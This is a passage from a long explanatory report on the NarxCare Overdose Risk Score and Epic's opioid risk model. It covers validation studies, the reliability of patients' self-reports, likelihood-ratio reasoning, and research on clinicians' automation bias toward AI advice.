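Outsiders have done little testing of the ORS. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three public studies, all of small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related outcomes somewhat, and about as well as counting simple "red flags" in the record. No study had tested whether the score works equally well for different kinds of patient, or whether showing it to clinicians leads to fewer overdoses. By contrast, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration have run randomised evaluations of what happens when staff use the agency's own risk tool, STORM, to direct a prevention programme.

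In 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ORS from Bamboo Health's published description, using California's PDMP from 2010 to 2023 and a national database of insurance claims from 2006 to 2022. They calculated the same kinds of input and fitted a logistic regression, as the company had. They then tried more elaborate methods, including neural networks, and added information about patients' neighbourhoods. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 across all their models, far below the company's 0.75.

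The researchers suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps. They also raise the possibility of data leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the inputs and makes a model look more accurate than it is. They don't claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong, and they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect.

None of the researchers' models predicted death. California's PDMP contains no diagnoses, so they treated receiving addiction medication as a sign of opioid addiction. This identifies people who obtained treatment, but it misses many who got methadone from specialist clinics. For the insurance claims, they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm, but that database leaves out people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also has no pharmacy identifiers, so the models could not count how many pharmacies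 a patient used.

The base rate probably explains most of the gap, although the paper treats it mainly as a problem for training. About 1% of the patients in the California data started addiction medication, and the claims data had about one patient with a recorded harm for every eight without. At those rates, Bamboo Health's reported sensitivity and specificity give a precision of about 3% for California and 27% for the claims data. A perfect copy of the ORS, performing as the company reports, would therefore have had a precision within the range that Wang and colleagues found.

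Their results are still useful because they show the precision of a model of this type on a realistic mixture of patients, and that it stayed low even with extra data and more sophisticated methods. But they are poor evidence that the ORS has undisclosed components, since ordinary arithmetic can account for the gap. They are no evidence either way about how well the ORS identifies people who will die.

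### The test of Epic's score

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals and clinics, has its own Opioid Risk Score, which is separate from NarxCare and draws on the whole health record. Its validation is more informative than anything published about NarxCare because independent researchers followed patients over time. In *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) studied 704,764 adults who visited primary care clinics in three health systems between April 2021 and December 2022. None had a diagnosis of opioid addiction at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them (0.3%) received that diagnosis or had an opioid overdose.

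Epic's model had rated 185 of those 2,362 patients as high risk, a sensitivity of 7.8%. It had also rated 2,480 patients who had neither outcome as high risk. Its specificity was high, at 99.65%, but its precision was only 6.9%. For every high-risk patient who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis, about 13 did not.

The model still ranked patients well. Its c-statistic was 0.815, meaning that a random patient who had an overdose or diagnosis would score higher than a random patient who did not about 82% of the time. Vendors and researchers often quote this measure. Because it doesn't change with the base rate, it is useful for comparing models but not for judging what a high score means for one person. *A systematic review of machine learning applications* identified eight models for predicting opioid overdose, with c-statistics of 0.85 to 0.95, in populations where between 0.04% and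 1.36% of people had the outcome. The model that Gellad and colleagues built from Pennsylvania's PDMP data reached 0.86 and beat simple measures such as opioid dose. Even so, of the people it ranked in the top 1% for risk, fewer than 1% died within six months.

Changing the threshold alone would not fix the problem with Epic's model. The model missed 92% of the patients it was meant to find because its threshold was so high, and a lower one would have produced more false alarms. In *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker told Filter that the missed patients worried her most, but that false alarms were already too frequent for clinical practice. The designers had accepted that only about one in ten flagged patients would have the outcome, but even fewer did.

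These results don't transfer directly to NarxCare. Epic's model had an easier target in one respect, since addiction diagnoses and overdoses together are more common than overdose deaths. The study also excluded everyone already diagnosed with opioid addiction, who are among the people most likely to overdose. But the pattern is very similar in Bamboo Health's training data, where a cut-off of 600 picks out 7.5% of the deaths and wrongly flags 0.6% of the survivors. It would be surprising if a score based only on prescriptions didn't have a problem found in a score based on the whole medical record.

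### Whether the ORS predicts anything

Bamboo Health answers that the ORS isn't a prediction. Its current FAQ states that the score "does not predict whether a patient will experience an unintentional overdose death". The company calls it a "correlative summary" and rejects the comparison with a credit score because it considers credit scores predictive.

The company used to describe the score differently. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) listed the ORS among its "Predictive Risk Scores", which used predictive models to "calculate a patient's risk" of outcomes such as overdose and addiction. Bamboo Health's *Product Overview NarxCare* (2022) still had the heading "Predictive risk scores". In September 2023 the company's Bamboo Health overview called the ORS an indicator of the "likelihood of an unintentional overdose death" and described it as "more predictive than any one factor". Appriss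 Health's *About NarxCare*, a leaflet for patients on the Florida health department's website, said the number corresponds to a patient's risk of unintentional overdose.

No risk score can tell whether a particular person will die, and a clinician who reads 650 as a forecast of death has misunderstood it. No one can read a probability of death off the screen either. If the company's newer wording means only this, it is true and the warning is useful.

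But the same is true of tools that everybody calls predictive. A weather forecast of a 30% chance of rain doesn't settle whether it will rain, and it is still a prediction. The ORS comes from a regression with death as its outcome, and the company judged it by measures of how well it separates people who died from people who survived. Changing the description from "likelihood" to "correlation" leaves the calculation exactly as it was. (It may matter to regulators, who treat some kinds of risk software as medical devices.)

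For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe, the distinction is hard to use. A patient's resemblance to people who died matters to that decision only if it helps predict what might happen to her, in which case the doctor needs to know how strong the prediction is. Otherwise, there is no reason to display it before the doctor prescribes, least of all under the name "Overdose Risk Score". Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) promotes the score as a way to identify patients who need frequent monitoring, a lower dose or naloxone, all of which are meant to prevent future harm.

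McElfresh and colleagues found the same conflict in earlier documents. Marketing material presented the scores as "raising awareness" and not as a basis for clinical decisions, while user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of the ORS. They point out that nobody can test whether a tool works until its maker has settled what it is for. Bamboo Health has to defend the estimate if it says the ORS estimates risk, but if it says the ORS is for awareness, a wrongful refusal looks like a clinician's misuse of the score.

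Patients can read in the FAQ that about 90% of people score below 400. A patient who scores 650 can therefore tell that her score is unusually high, but not whether her chance of dying is one in two or one in several hundred.

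## How far a patient's own account can be trusted as evidence

The ORS is weak evidence about any one patient, but the patient's own account isn't necessarily strong evidence either. People who want opioids sometimes lie, and honest people forget or miscount. The value of an account depends largely on whether anyone can check it and on what the patient might lose by answering honestly.

### Reports of pain

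The International Association for the Study of Pain has defined pain since 2020 as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. This definition covers people in pain even when a doctor can find no injury. The association's notes say that pain is always personal, that it differs from activity in the nerves that detect damage, and that "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected".

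No test can show that a report of pain is false. A scan might show the bone damage in Elizabeth Amirault's hip, but it can't show how much the hip hurts, and people with similar scans often report very different pain. Even software that estimates pain from a scan has to be trained on patients' reports. A clinician who disregards the report has only weaker evidence, such as how the patient moves or sleeps.

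Someone who wants opioids to sell can also describe severe pain, and no instrument can disprove the claim. But accepting a patient's report doesn't commit a doctor to any particular drug. A doctor can believe that Amirault is in agony and still think opioids would do her more harm than good. A high risk score, however, is no reason to doubt that she is in pain.

### Reports of drug use

In *Agreement between self-reported illicit drug use and biological samples*, Bharat, Webb and colleagues (2023) pooled 207 studies that compared people's reports of illegal drug use with tests of their urine, saliva or hair. Overall agreement was good to excellent. People's reports were generally reliable in clinical trials and in settings where their answers had no consequences for them. Reports also matched the tests better when researchers had told participants beforehand that they would be tested.

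A patient asking for an opioid is in a different position, since she could be refused the prescription if she gives a wrong answer. Fishbain and colleagues (1999) studied people closer to her situation in *Validity of self-reported drug use in chronic pain patients*. They interviewed 274 people admitted to a pain facility and then obtained urine samples from 226 of them. Twenty of the 226 (8.8%) had given incorrect information about their current drug use, most often about illegal drugs. This is reassuring about pain patients in general but less so about those with something to hide, because only 8.4% of those tested had cannabis or cocaine in their urine, so most had no illegal drug to conceal.

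Patients can also be wrong about their prescribed drugs without hiding anything. Ready and colleagues (1982) found that pain patients tended to underestimate how much medication they took, especially opioids. In *Agreement between Patient-reported Pain Medication Use and Electronic Medical Record Data*, a study of people who had amputations, patients and their medical records agreed about opioid use 81% of the time overall but only 68% four months after surgery. Some of those disagreements may have come from errors in the record, which can list a drug that the patient has stopped taking.

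*Agreement between self-reported psychoactive substance use and urine toxicology results* (Moreno, Duprey and colleagues, 2019) studied 153 people with opioid addiction admitted to a Boston hospital. It compared the drug history in each patient's notes with a urine screen for 11 substances. The history and the screen agreed in 81.3% of the 1,683 comparisons, but the rate varied greatly by drug.

| Substance | Reported and detected | Reported, not detected | Detected, not reported | Agreement |
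|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phencyclidine (PCP) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98.7% |
| Cocaine | 27 | 6 | 23 | 81.0% |
| Heroin (by a breakdown product) | 2 | 50 | 0 | 67.3% |
| Benzodiazepines | 41 | 14 | 38 | 66.0% |
| Opiates | 11 | 0 | 66 | 56.9% |

The overall agreement rate makes patients' accounts look more reliable than they are. In 1,220 of the 1,369 agreements, the patient hadn't reported the drug and the test hadn't found it, which is to be expected when hardly anyone takes the drug. Across all 11 substances, patients had reported the drug in only 149 of the 327 cases where the test was positive, or 46%.

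The opiate figures probably overstate concealment. Heroin breaks down into morphine, which the opiate test detects. The researchers counted 52 patients as reporting heroin but only 11 as reporting opiates, so some of the 66 "unreported" results may belong to people who had reported heroin. Hospital staff may also have given some patients opiates or benzodiazepines before taking the sample. Neither problem should affect the cocaine results much, and 23 of the 50 people who tested positive for cocaine had no cocaine use recorded in their history.

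The heroin row shows the opposite error, since all 50 disagreements involved patients who reported using heroin when the test found none. Heroin's breakdown product disappears quickly, and Moreno and colleagues suggest that many patients had unknowingly bought fentanyl, which the hospital's screen didn't cover. A doctor who trusted the test over these patients would have been wrong to call them liars. The researchers also found three positive results that ordinary psychiatric medicines might have caused.

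Denial is more common in some places than others. In *Validity of self-reported substance use*, a study of about 1,000 people in Rafsanjan, Iran, 39% of those with opioids in their urine reported using them when researchers asked, and 50% did when primary care staff asked. Fear of punishment or stigma can lead people to deny drug use as easily as addiction can. A pain patient who hides her cannabis use because she expects the clinic to drop her may still be telling the truth about her pain.

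### What the questionnaires ask

Many clinics and pharmacies collect patients' accounts through standard questionnaires. One of these, the Opioid Risk Tool, has ten items on age, personal and family history of substance abuse, psychiatric disorders and childhood sexual abuse. A score of 8 or more counts as high risk. A 2019 revision dropped the question about sexual abuse and gave each remaining item one point. *Evaluation of a Program to Screen Patients in Community Pharmacies* describes a programme in which North Dakota pharmacies use the original tool to screen patients before supplying opioids.

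Patients' answers to the Opioid Risk Tool don't predict addiction very well. *Strategies to Identify Patient Risks of Prescription Opioid Addiction* (Klimas, Gorfinkel and colleagues, 2019) reviewed ways of predicting addiction in people starting opioids for pain and reported the results as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how common a result is among people with a condition divided by how common it is among people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative. The ratio was 1.5 for a high score on the tool and 0.90 for a lower score, and neither was clearly different from 1. Results from other studies vary widely, and *A systematic review of assessment approaches to predict opioid misuse* reports sensitivities from 0.20 to 0.99.

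Single facts sometimes did better than whole questionnaires. A past diagnosis of opioid addiction had a likelihood ratio between 17 and 22, which would raise a patient's risk of becoming addicted from Klimas and colleagues' baseline of 2.5% to between 30% and 36%. The diagnoses came from insurance data, but a patient could supply the same fact. However, admitting to past addiction adds points on the Opioid Risk Tool, so if a clinic refuses opioids to high scorers, patients have a reason to hide it.

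Two other questionnaires ask mainly about a patient's current situation. One, the World Health Organization's ASSIST (Alcohol, Smoking and Substance Involvement Screening Test), asks about recent use of each drug, cravings, resulting problems and failed attempts to cut down. *Screening for Substance Use Disorder among Incarcerated Men* gives the usual cut-offs for a drug as 4 for moderate risk and 27 for high risk, on a scale from 0 to 39. A patient can therefore score as moderate risk without being close to addiction.

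Australia's Routine Opioid Outcome Monitoring (ROOM) questionnaire has 12 items on pain, mood, alcohol, constipation and signs of opioid addiction. The addiction items cover whether patients have taken more than prescribed, worried about their opioids, lost interest in usual activities because of them, or felt slowed down or sedated by them. Someone taking a high dose exactly as prescribed could well answer yes to the item on sedation.

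### The study that tested Narx Scores against patients' answers

Bamboo Health's best evidence for the Narx Score relies on patients' own answers to the ASSIST questionnaire. In *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program*, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared opioid Narx Scores with the answers of adults collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. They treated the answers as the "gold standard" and used machine learning to find the score thresholds that best matched the ASSIST risk levels.

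| | ASSIST: low risk | ASSIST: moderate or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narx Score: low risk | 37.0% | 13.4% |
| Narx Score: moderate or high risk | 17.2% | 32.3% |

The score and the questionnaire agreed for 69.3% of people. The score flagged about 71% of those whose answers showed a risk and about 32% of those whose answers did not, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, which is useful but modest. The ratio may be slightly too high if the researchers measured accuracy on the same people they used to choose the thresholds.

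The paper's conclusion gives a much higher accuracy of 86.5%. That number matches the percentage of people for whom the measures agreed plus the 17.2% whom the score wrongly flagged. The researchers counted the wrongly flagged people as successes because they tended to have more pain and disability, so a pharmacist who followed up the flag might find they needed better pain treatment. This makes sense if the pharmacist responds by asking about pain, but not by refusing the prescription, since about one in three flagged people had low-risk answers and many of them were in more pain than other patients.

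The 13.4% whom the score missed reported more past overdoses and more use of other substances than other participants. Their own accounts to the researchers are the only evidence that the score missed them.

Bamboo Health (2021) welcomed the study as independent, and its president said it confirmed what the company knew about NarxCare's ability to help assess "risk of unintentional overdose death". The study measured how well the Narx Score matched what patients said about their own drug use. It didn't measure deaths or test the ORS.

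The study can show that the score works only if patients' answers are reliable, which makes it awkward to cite as a reason to trust the score over the patient. If the answers are reliable, a pharmacist could ask the questions directly and get better information than the score provides. However, people may answer a research survey honestly and then lie to a pharmacist who can refuse them, so researchers can use honest survey answers to calibrate a score for situations where honesty is in doubt. This supports using the score as a substitute for candid answers, but gives no reason to prefer it when a patient is being candid.

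Cochran's team has since designed a trial that includes the patient's answers, but only after the score. *CTN-0138* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for 80 Ohio pharmacies, half of which will use the new procedure. When a patient's Narx Score passes a threshold, the pharmacist asks the ASSIST questions about prescription opioids. A patient whose answers show low risk gets questions about pain and, if needed, information about managing it without opioids. Patients at higher risk get counselling, a referral for naloxone and, in the most serious cases, a call to their own doctor. The protocol states that the goal is not to deny anyone opioids. The University of Utah's registry entry for the trial gives a start date of January 2025 and lists it as active but not recruiting.

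The trial's main measure of success is weak. A patient counts as improved if her Narx Score falls to a lower risk band within 180 days of the last session, but her score would also fall if her doctor simply stopped prescribing to her. Fatal overdoses are a secondary outcome.

### Australian flags and the ROOM questionnaire

Picco, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Prescription-Opioid-Related Risks Using Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs’ Algorithms*, found even less agreement between prescription records and patients' answers. They studied 119 people who regularly collected opioids from pharmacies in Victoria and New South Wales. Each person filled in ROOM, and the researchers used the person's last 90 days of prescriptions to work out whether they would have triggered an alert under Victoria's published rules for high doses and dangerous drug combinations.

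Forty-six people would have received an alert, and 94 had at least one of the risks the researchers took from ROOM: severe pain, depression, risky drinking and probable opioid addiction. Thirty-seven people were in both groups, about as many as chance would produce. The other 57 people with a ROOM risk would have received no alert.

Some of that mismatch is unsurprising, because a dispensing record wouldn't be expected to detect heavy drinking, and a category that includes 79% of the sample isn't very selective. The addiction result is more informative. Of the 37 people whose answers suggested opioid addiction, 12 (32%) would have received an alert, compared with 34 of the other 82 (41%). An alert was therefore slightly less common among people with signs of addiction (likelihood ratio about 0.8). With so few people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the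 data don't show that an alert makes addiction less likely, but they do suggest that these alerts provide little information about addiction.

The study tested Australian alerts, not NarxCare. Those alerts used dose and drug combinations but not the number of prescribers or pharmacies, which Narx Scores include and which may carry more information about misuse. The reference standard was again patients' own answers, and these patients had volunteered for a study. If many of them hid an addiction, the comparison would understate how well the alerts work.

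### Combining a flag with what the patient says

A clinician doesn't have to choose between the record and the patient. Likelihood ratios provide a way to use both:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the statement

The prior odds are the odds of misuse before anyone looks at the score, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking both pieces of evidence into account. The probability of misuse equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

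Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a clinic's patients misuse the controlled drugs dispensed in their names. The prior odds of misuse are then 5 to 95, or 0.053. Suppose also that a flag is three times as common among patients who misuse their drugs as among those who don't, which is close to the ratio of between 3.2 and 3.4 that Klimas and colleagues found for daily doses above 120 MME. The flag raises the odds to 0.158, or about a 14% chance of misuse.

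The patient then says that she isn't misusing anything. If 90% of people who misuse their drugs would deny it, and 99% of other people would too, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91, and barely changes the probability of misuse. But suppose she says the prescriptions were for her dog, and the vet's record confirms it. If such a record is 20 times as likely when there is no misuse, its likelihood ratio is 0.05.

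| Evidence | Calculation of the odds | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 / 95 = 0.053 | 5% |
| Flag | 0.053 × 3 = 0.158 | 13.6% |
| Flag and bare denial | 0.158 × 0.91 = 0.144 | 12.6% |
| Flag and vet's record | 0.158 × 0.05 = 0.0079 | 0.8% |
| Flag and admission of misuse | 0.158 × 10 = 1.58 | 61% |

The last row uses the same assumptions as the denial. If 10% of people who misuse their drugs would admit it and 1% of others would mistakenly say they do, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 10. Although both are the patient's word, an admission is far stronger evidence than a denial because few people have any reason to make a false admission.

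The assumption about denials may be too harsh. In Moreno and colleagues' cocaine results, 46% of people who tested positive hadn't reported the drug, compared with 94% of those who tested negative, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.49. A denial with that ratio would lower the flagged patient's risk to about 7%. But the hospital patients may have had less to lose by admitting drug use than someone asking for opioids. A clinic can influence how much its patients have to lose. If it drops those who admit to a problem, more of them will deny it, and denials from honest patients will become weaker evidence too.

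The result also depends on how likely misuse was to begin with. Cochran's team reports that 20% to 40% of people collecting opioids in its earlier pharmacy studies were misusing them, which means using them in any way other than as prescribed. Starting from 30%, the flag raises the chance of misuse to 56%. The confirmed explanation still lowers that figure far more than the denial does: the vet's record reduces it to 6%, and a bare denial leaves it at 54%.

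### When the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the flag and the statement are independent both among patients who misuse their drugs and among those who don't. Within each group, flagged patients must be as likely to make the statement as unflagged ones.

Multiplying likelihood ratios fails most obviously when two pieces of evidence come from the same record. A high Narx Score, a high ORS and a pharmacist's note calling the patient "high risk" might all reflect the same six prescriptions. If a doctor gave each score a ratio of 3 and multiplied them, the estimated chance of misuse would rise to 32%, although the second score might have added almost no new information.

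Severe pain could make both the flag and the ROOM questionnaire wrong for the same reason. It leads to higher doses, which trigger flags and can also make a patient feel sedated, and feeling sedated counts towards addiction on the questionnaire.

An explanation can also change what the flag means. The ratio of 0.05 suits a patient whose only recorded controlled drugs were for her dog. Kathryn's record included her dogs' drugs, but she also took opioids for endometriosis. If the dogs' prescriptions were the whole reason for a flag like hers, the vet's record would cancel the flag and return the chance of misuse to the original 5%, but it wouldn't show that she was safer than other people taking opioids. The correct ratio for a statement is the one that applies among patients *who already have that flag*, and in her case it would be about one third.

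### What to accept and what to check

Clinicians should accept a patient's report of pain as evidence of pain, because there is no better evidence. They should usually accept admissions of risky drug use too. These admissions are the most useful thing a patient can say about her own risk, and patients will make more of them if the clinic responds with help.

A clinician should check a patient's explanation for an odd record before deciding. Calling a vet or looking up five doctors' addresses takes a few minutes and can change the estimate more than the score did. If nobody answers the phone, the explanation is unconfirmed, but that doesn't make it false.

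Denials are harder to judge. Moreno and colleagues suggest relying on what patients say and keeping urine tests mainly for those who can't communicate or don't know what they took. That may work in a hospital that is treating addiction anyway, but it relies too heavily on the patient's word for a clinic deciding whether to start opioids, given how many patients did not report cocaine use. When the answer would change the treatment, a urine test is reasonable, provided the patient consents and a laboratory checks any unexpected result. Telling the patient about the test beforehand is fairer, and Bharat and colleagues' results suggest it may also produce a more honest answer.

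Clinicians who always trusted the score over the patient would have to ignore the vet's record, and would learn nothing from patients who report a danger their scores missed. But if they always believed the patient, they would dismiss a flag because of a bare denial, which should weaken it only a little.

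## Why clinicians and pharmacists follow the score

A clinician who weighed the evidence properly would let a vet's record outweigh a flag. But Elizabeth Amirault says the nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne refused her based on her score alone. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. Another is self-protection. A prescriber or pharmacist who thinks a score is wrong may still refuse to supply the drug, because supplying it could lead to an investigation. Training might reduce automation bias, but it won't remove the fear of being investigated, which has some basis.

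### Errors of commission and omission

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which someone adopts a wrong output without checking it, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Refusing Kathryn opioids because of her dogs' prescriptions would be an error of commission, while not asking about street drugs or offering naloxone because a patient's score was low would be an error of omission. Low scorers accounted for most of the deaths in Bamboo Health's training data, so errors of omission could be just as serious. We hear less about them, probably because a patient with a low score gets her prescription and has nothing to complain about at the time.

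Most experiments on automation bias use an AI system that names a diagnosis or a dose, which researchers can mark as right or wrong. A Narx Score doesn't recommend anything. Even when the software calculates it correctly, a clinician can go wrong by treating it as the answer to a question it doesn't address, such as whether this patient should have opioids for a damaged hip.

### Doctors given wrong advice

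*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

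The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice. A doctor working alone might also have scored less than 84.9%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the advice. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

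The harm was concentrated in cases where doctors thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. In 48 cases a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of these, including 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported the AI and 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign this support at random, and doctors who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, doctors were clearly using some judgement, because, as Chanda and colleagues point out, blind deference would have led them to give way almost every time.

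An experiment with numerical risk estimates more closely resembles seeing an opioid score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short interpretation. Some trainees saw an estimate that fitted the case, and others saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

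Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate fit the case and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was only 3 out of 5, so people may follow a number they only half trust. This trial also lacked a group without AI, and it was small and artificial, with 20 trainees reading text.

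These results fit earlier research. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They abandoned a good estimate for a bad one about 7% of the time, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger. Participants who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

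### Seeing the number first

Part of the problem is anchoring, in which the first piece of information someone gets has too much influence on what they conclude. Researchers often measure the influence of advice like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. In a study of general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk, the average was 54%.

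Moving halfway toward advice can be sensible if the advice is good, independent of your own view and about the same quantity. An opioid score doesn't meet the last condition because it isn't a probability of misuse. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that a patient is misusing her drugs, sees a score of 650, takes it to mean about 65%, and moves halfway, to 35%. The earlier calculation for a flagged patient, which also started from 5%, gave about 14%.

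A score's position on the screen may encourage this kind of reading. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) describes Narx Scores displayed next to a patient's height, weight and allergies. Bamboo Health compares a Narx Score to blood pressure to make the reasonable point that no single value is normal for everyone. But a doctor who doubts a blood pressure reading can take another, whereas running the Narx report again on the same entries will give the same score.

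The company's advice to look at the scores early in the visit has some merit, because a doctor who first sees a score after the patient has left can't ask the patient about it. But she could also hear the patient's account first and open the score before the appointment ends.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* by Orson Xu and colleagues (2026), in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The doctors' accuracy held up well overall when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation.

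Forming a view first can also lead clinicians to reject correct advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't make them slower.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no harm from showing doctors the AI's opinion first. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see it either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, and the researchers hadn't added any errors.

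These findings are compatible because showing advice first gives it more influence, which helps if the advice is better than the doctor's judgement and hurts if it is worse. In Bamboo Health's later data, the ORS flagged survivors almost as often as people who died, so there seems to be little reason to want a doctor to anchor on the score.

### Whether explanations, training or experience help

Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a deliberately biased AI system made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of its reasoning didn't remove the effect. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues' results show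 how this could happen, since a source that seemed to support a wrong answer made doctors more likely to accept it.

An explanation of a Narx Score could mislead in the same way. Suppose Kathryn's doctor saw "multiple prescribers" on the screen as the reason for her high score. That would be true of her record and would make the score more persuasive, but it wouldn't reveal that some of the prescribers were vets. The prescription list is more useful because a clinician can find facts in it that count against the score.

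The doctors in Pakistan made more mistakes when given flawed advice, even after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced the problem, but we can't tell because the study had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience usually helps. The table combines the trainee study with a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

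| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, years 1–3 (next step in breast cases) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees, years 4–5 (next step in breast cases) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (mammograms) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (mammograms) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (mammograms) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

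The senior trainees were almost unaffected, while the most experienced radiologists in the other study still lost nearly half their accuracy. The two experiments used different tasks. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which may be why they trusted the system so much.

Experience may protect clinicians less when they use opioid scores. A radiologist can check an AI's suggestion against the image, and gets better at this with years of practice. A clinician looking at a high Narx Score can check the prescriptions, but can't see the patient's pain or know which pills the patient took. Even a pain specialist with decades of experience may have little besides the patient's word to weigh against the score. The same review reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

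### Doctors who ignore the machine

Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a screen of AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw six patients. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Senior doctors did not do significantly better than junior ones.

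The conditions in this experiment made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they gave their own answer first. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. A pharmacist with a queue and an official-looking score is in a much worse position to catch them.

A scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, while others distrusted the systems and dismissed their alerts. The same people can do both. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

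Some clinicians therefore presumably ignore a high Narx Score, sometimes even when it points to a real danger such as an overlapping sedative. Patients who get their prescriptions this way don't appear in news stories about NarxCare, so we can't tell from those stories whether clinicians more often follow a high score or ignore it.

### What this means for opioid scores

None of these experiments used a Narx Score or an ORS, and direct evidence of automation bias with opioid scores is thin. Buonora and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear exactly how clinicians use the scores. They also note the company's promotional claim that NarxCare could affect more than a billion patient encounters a year, but this claim about reach doesn't show how often NarxCare changes a decision.

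The closest parallel may be an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), in which 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome straight after deciding, so they had a chance to discover this.

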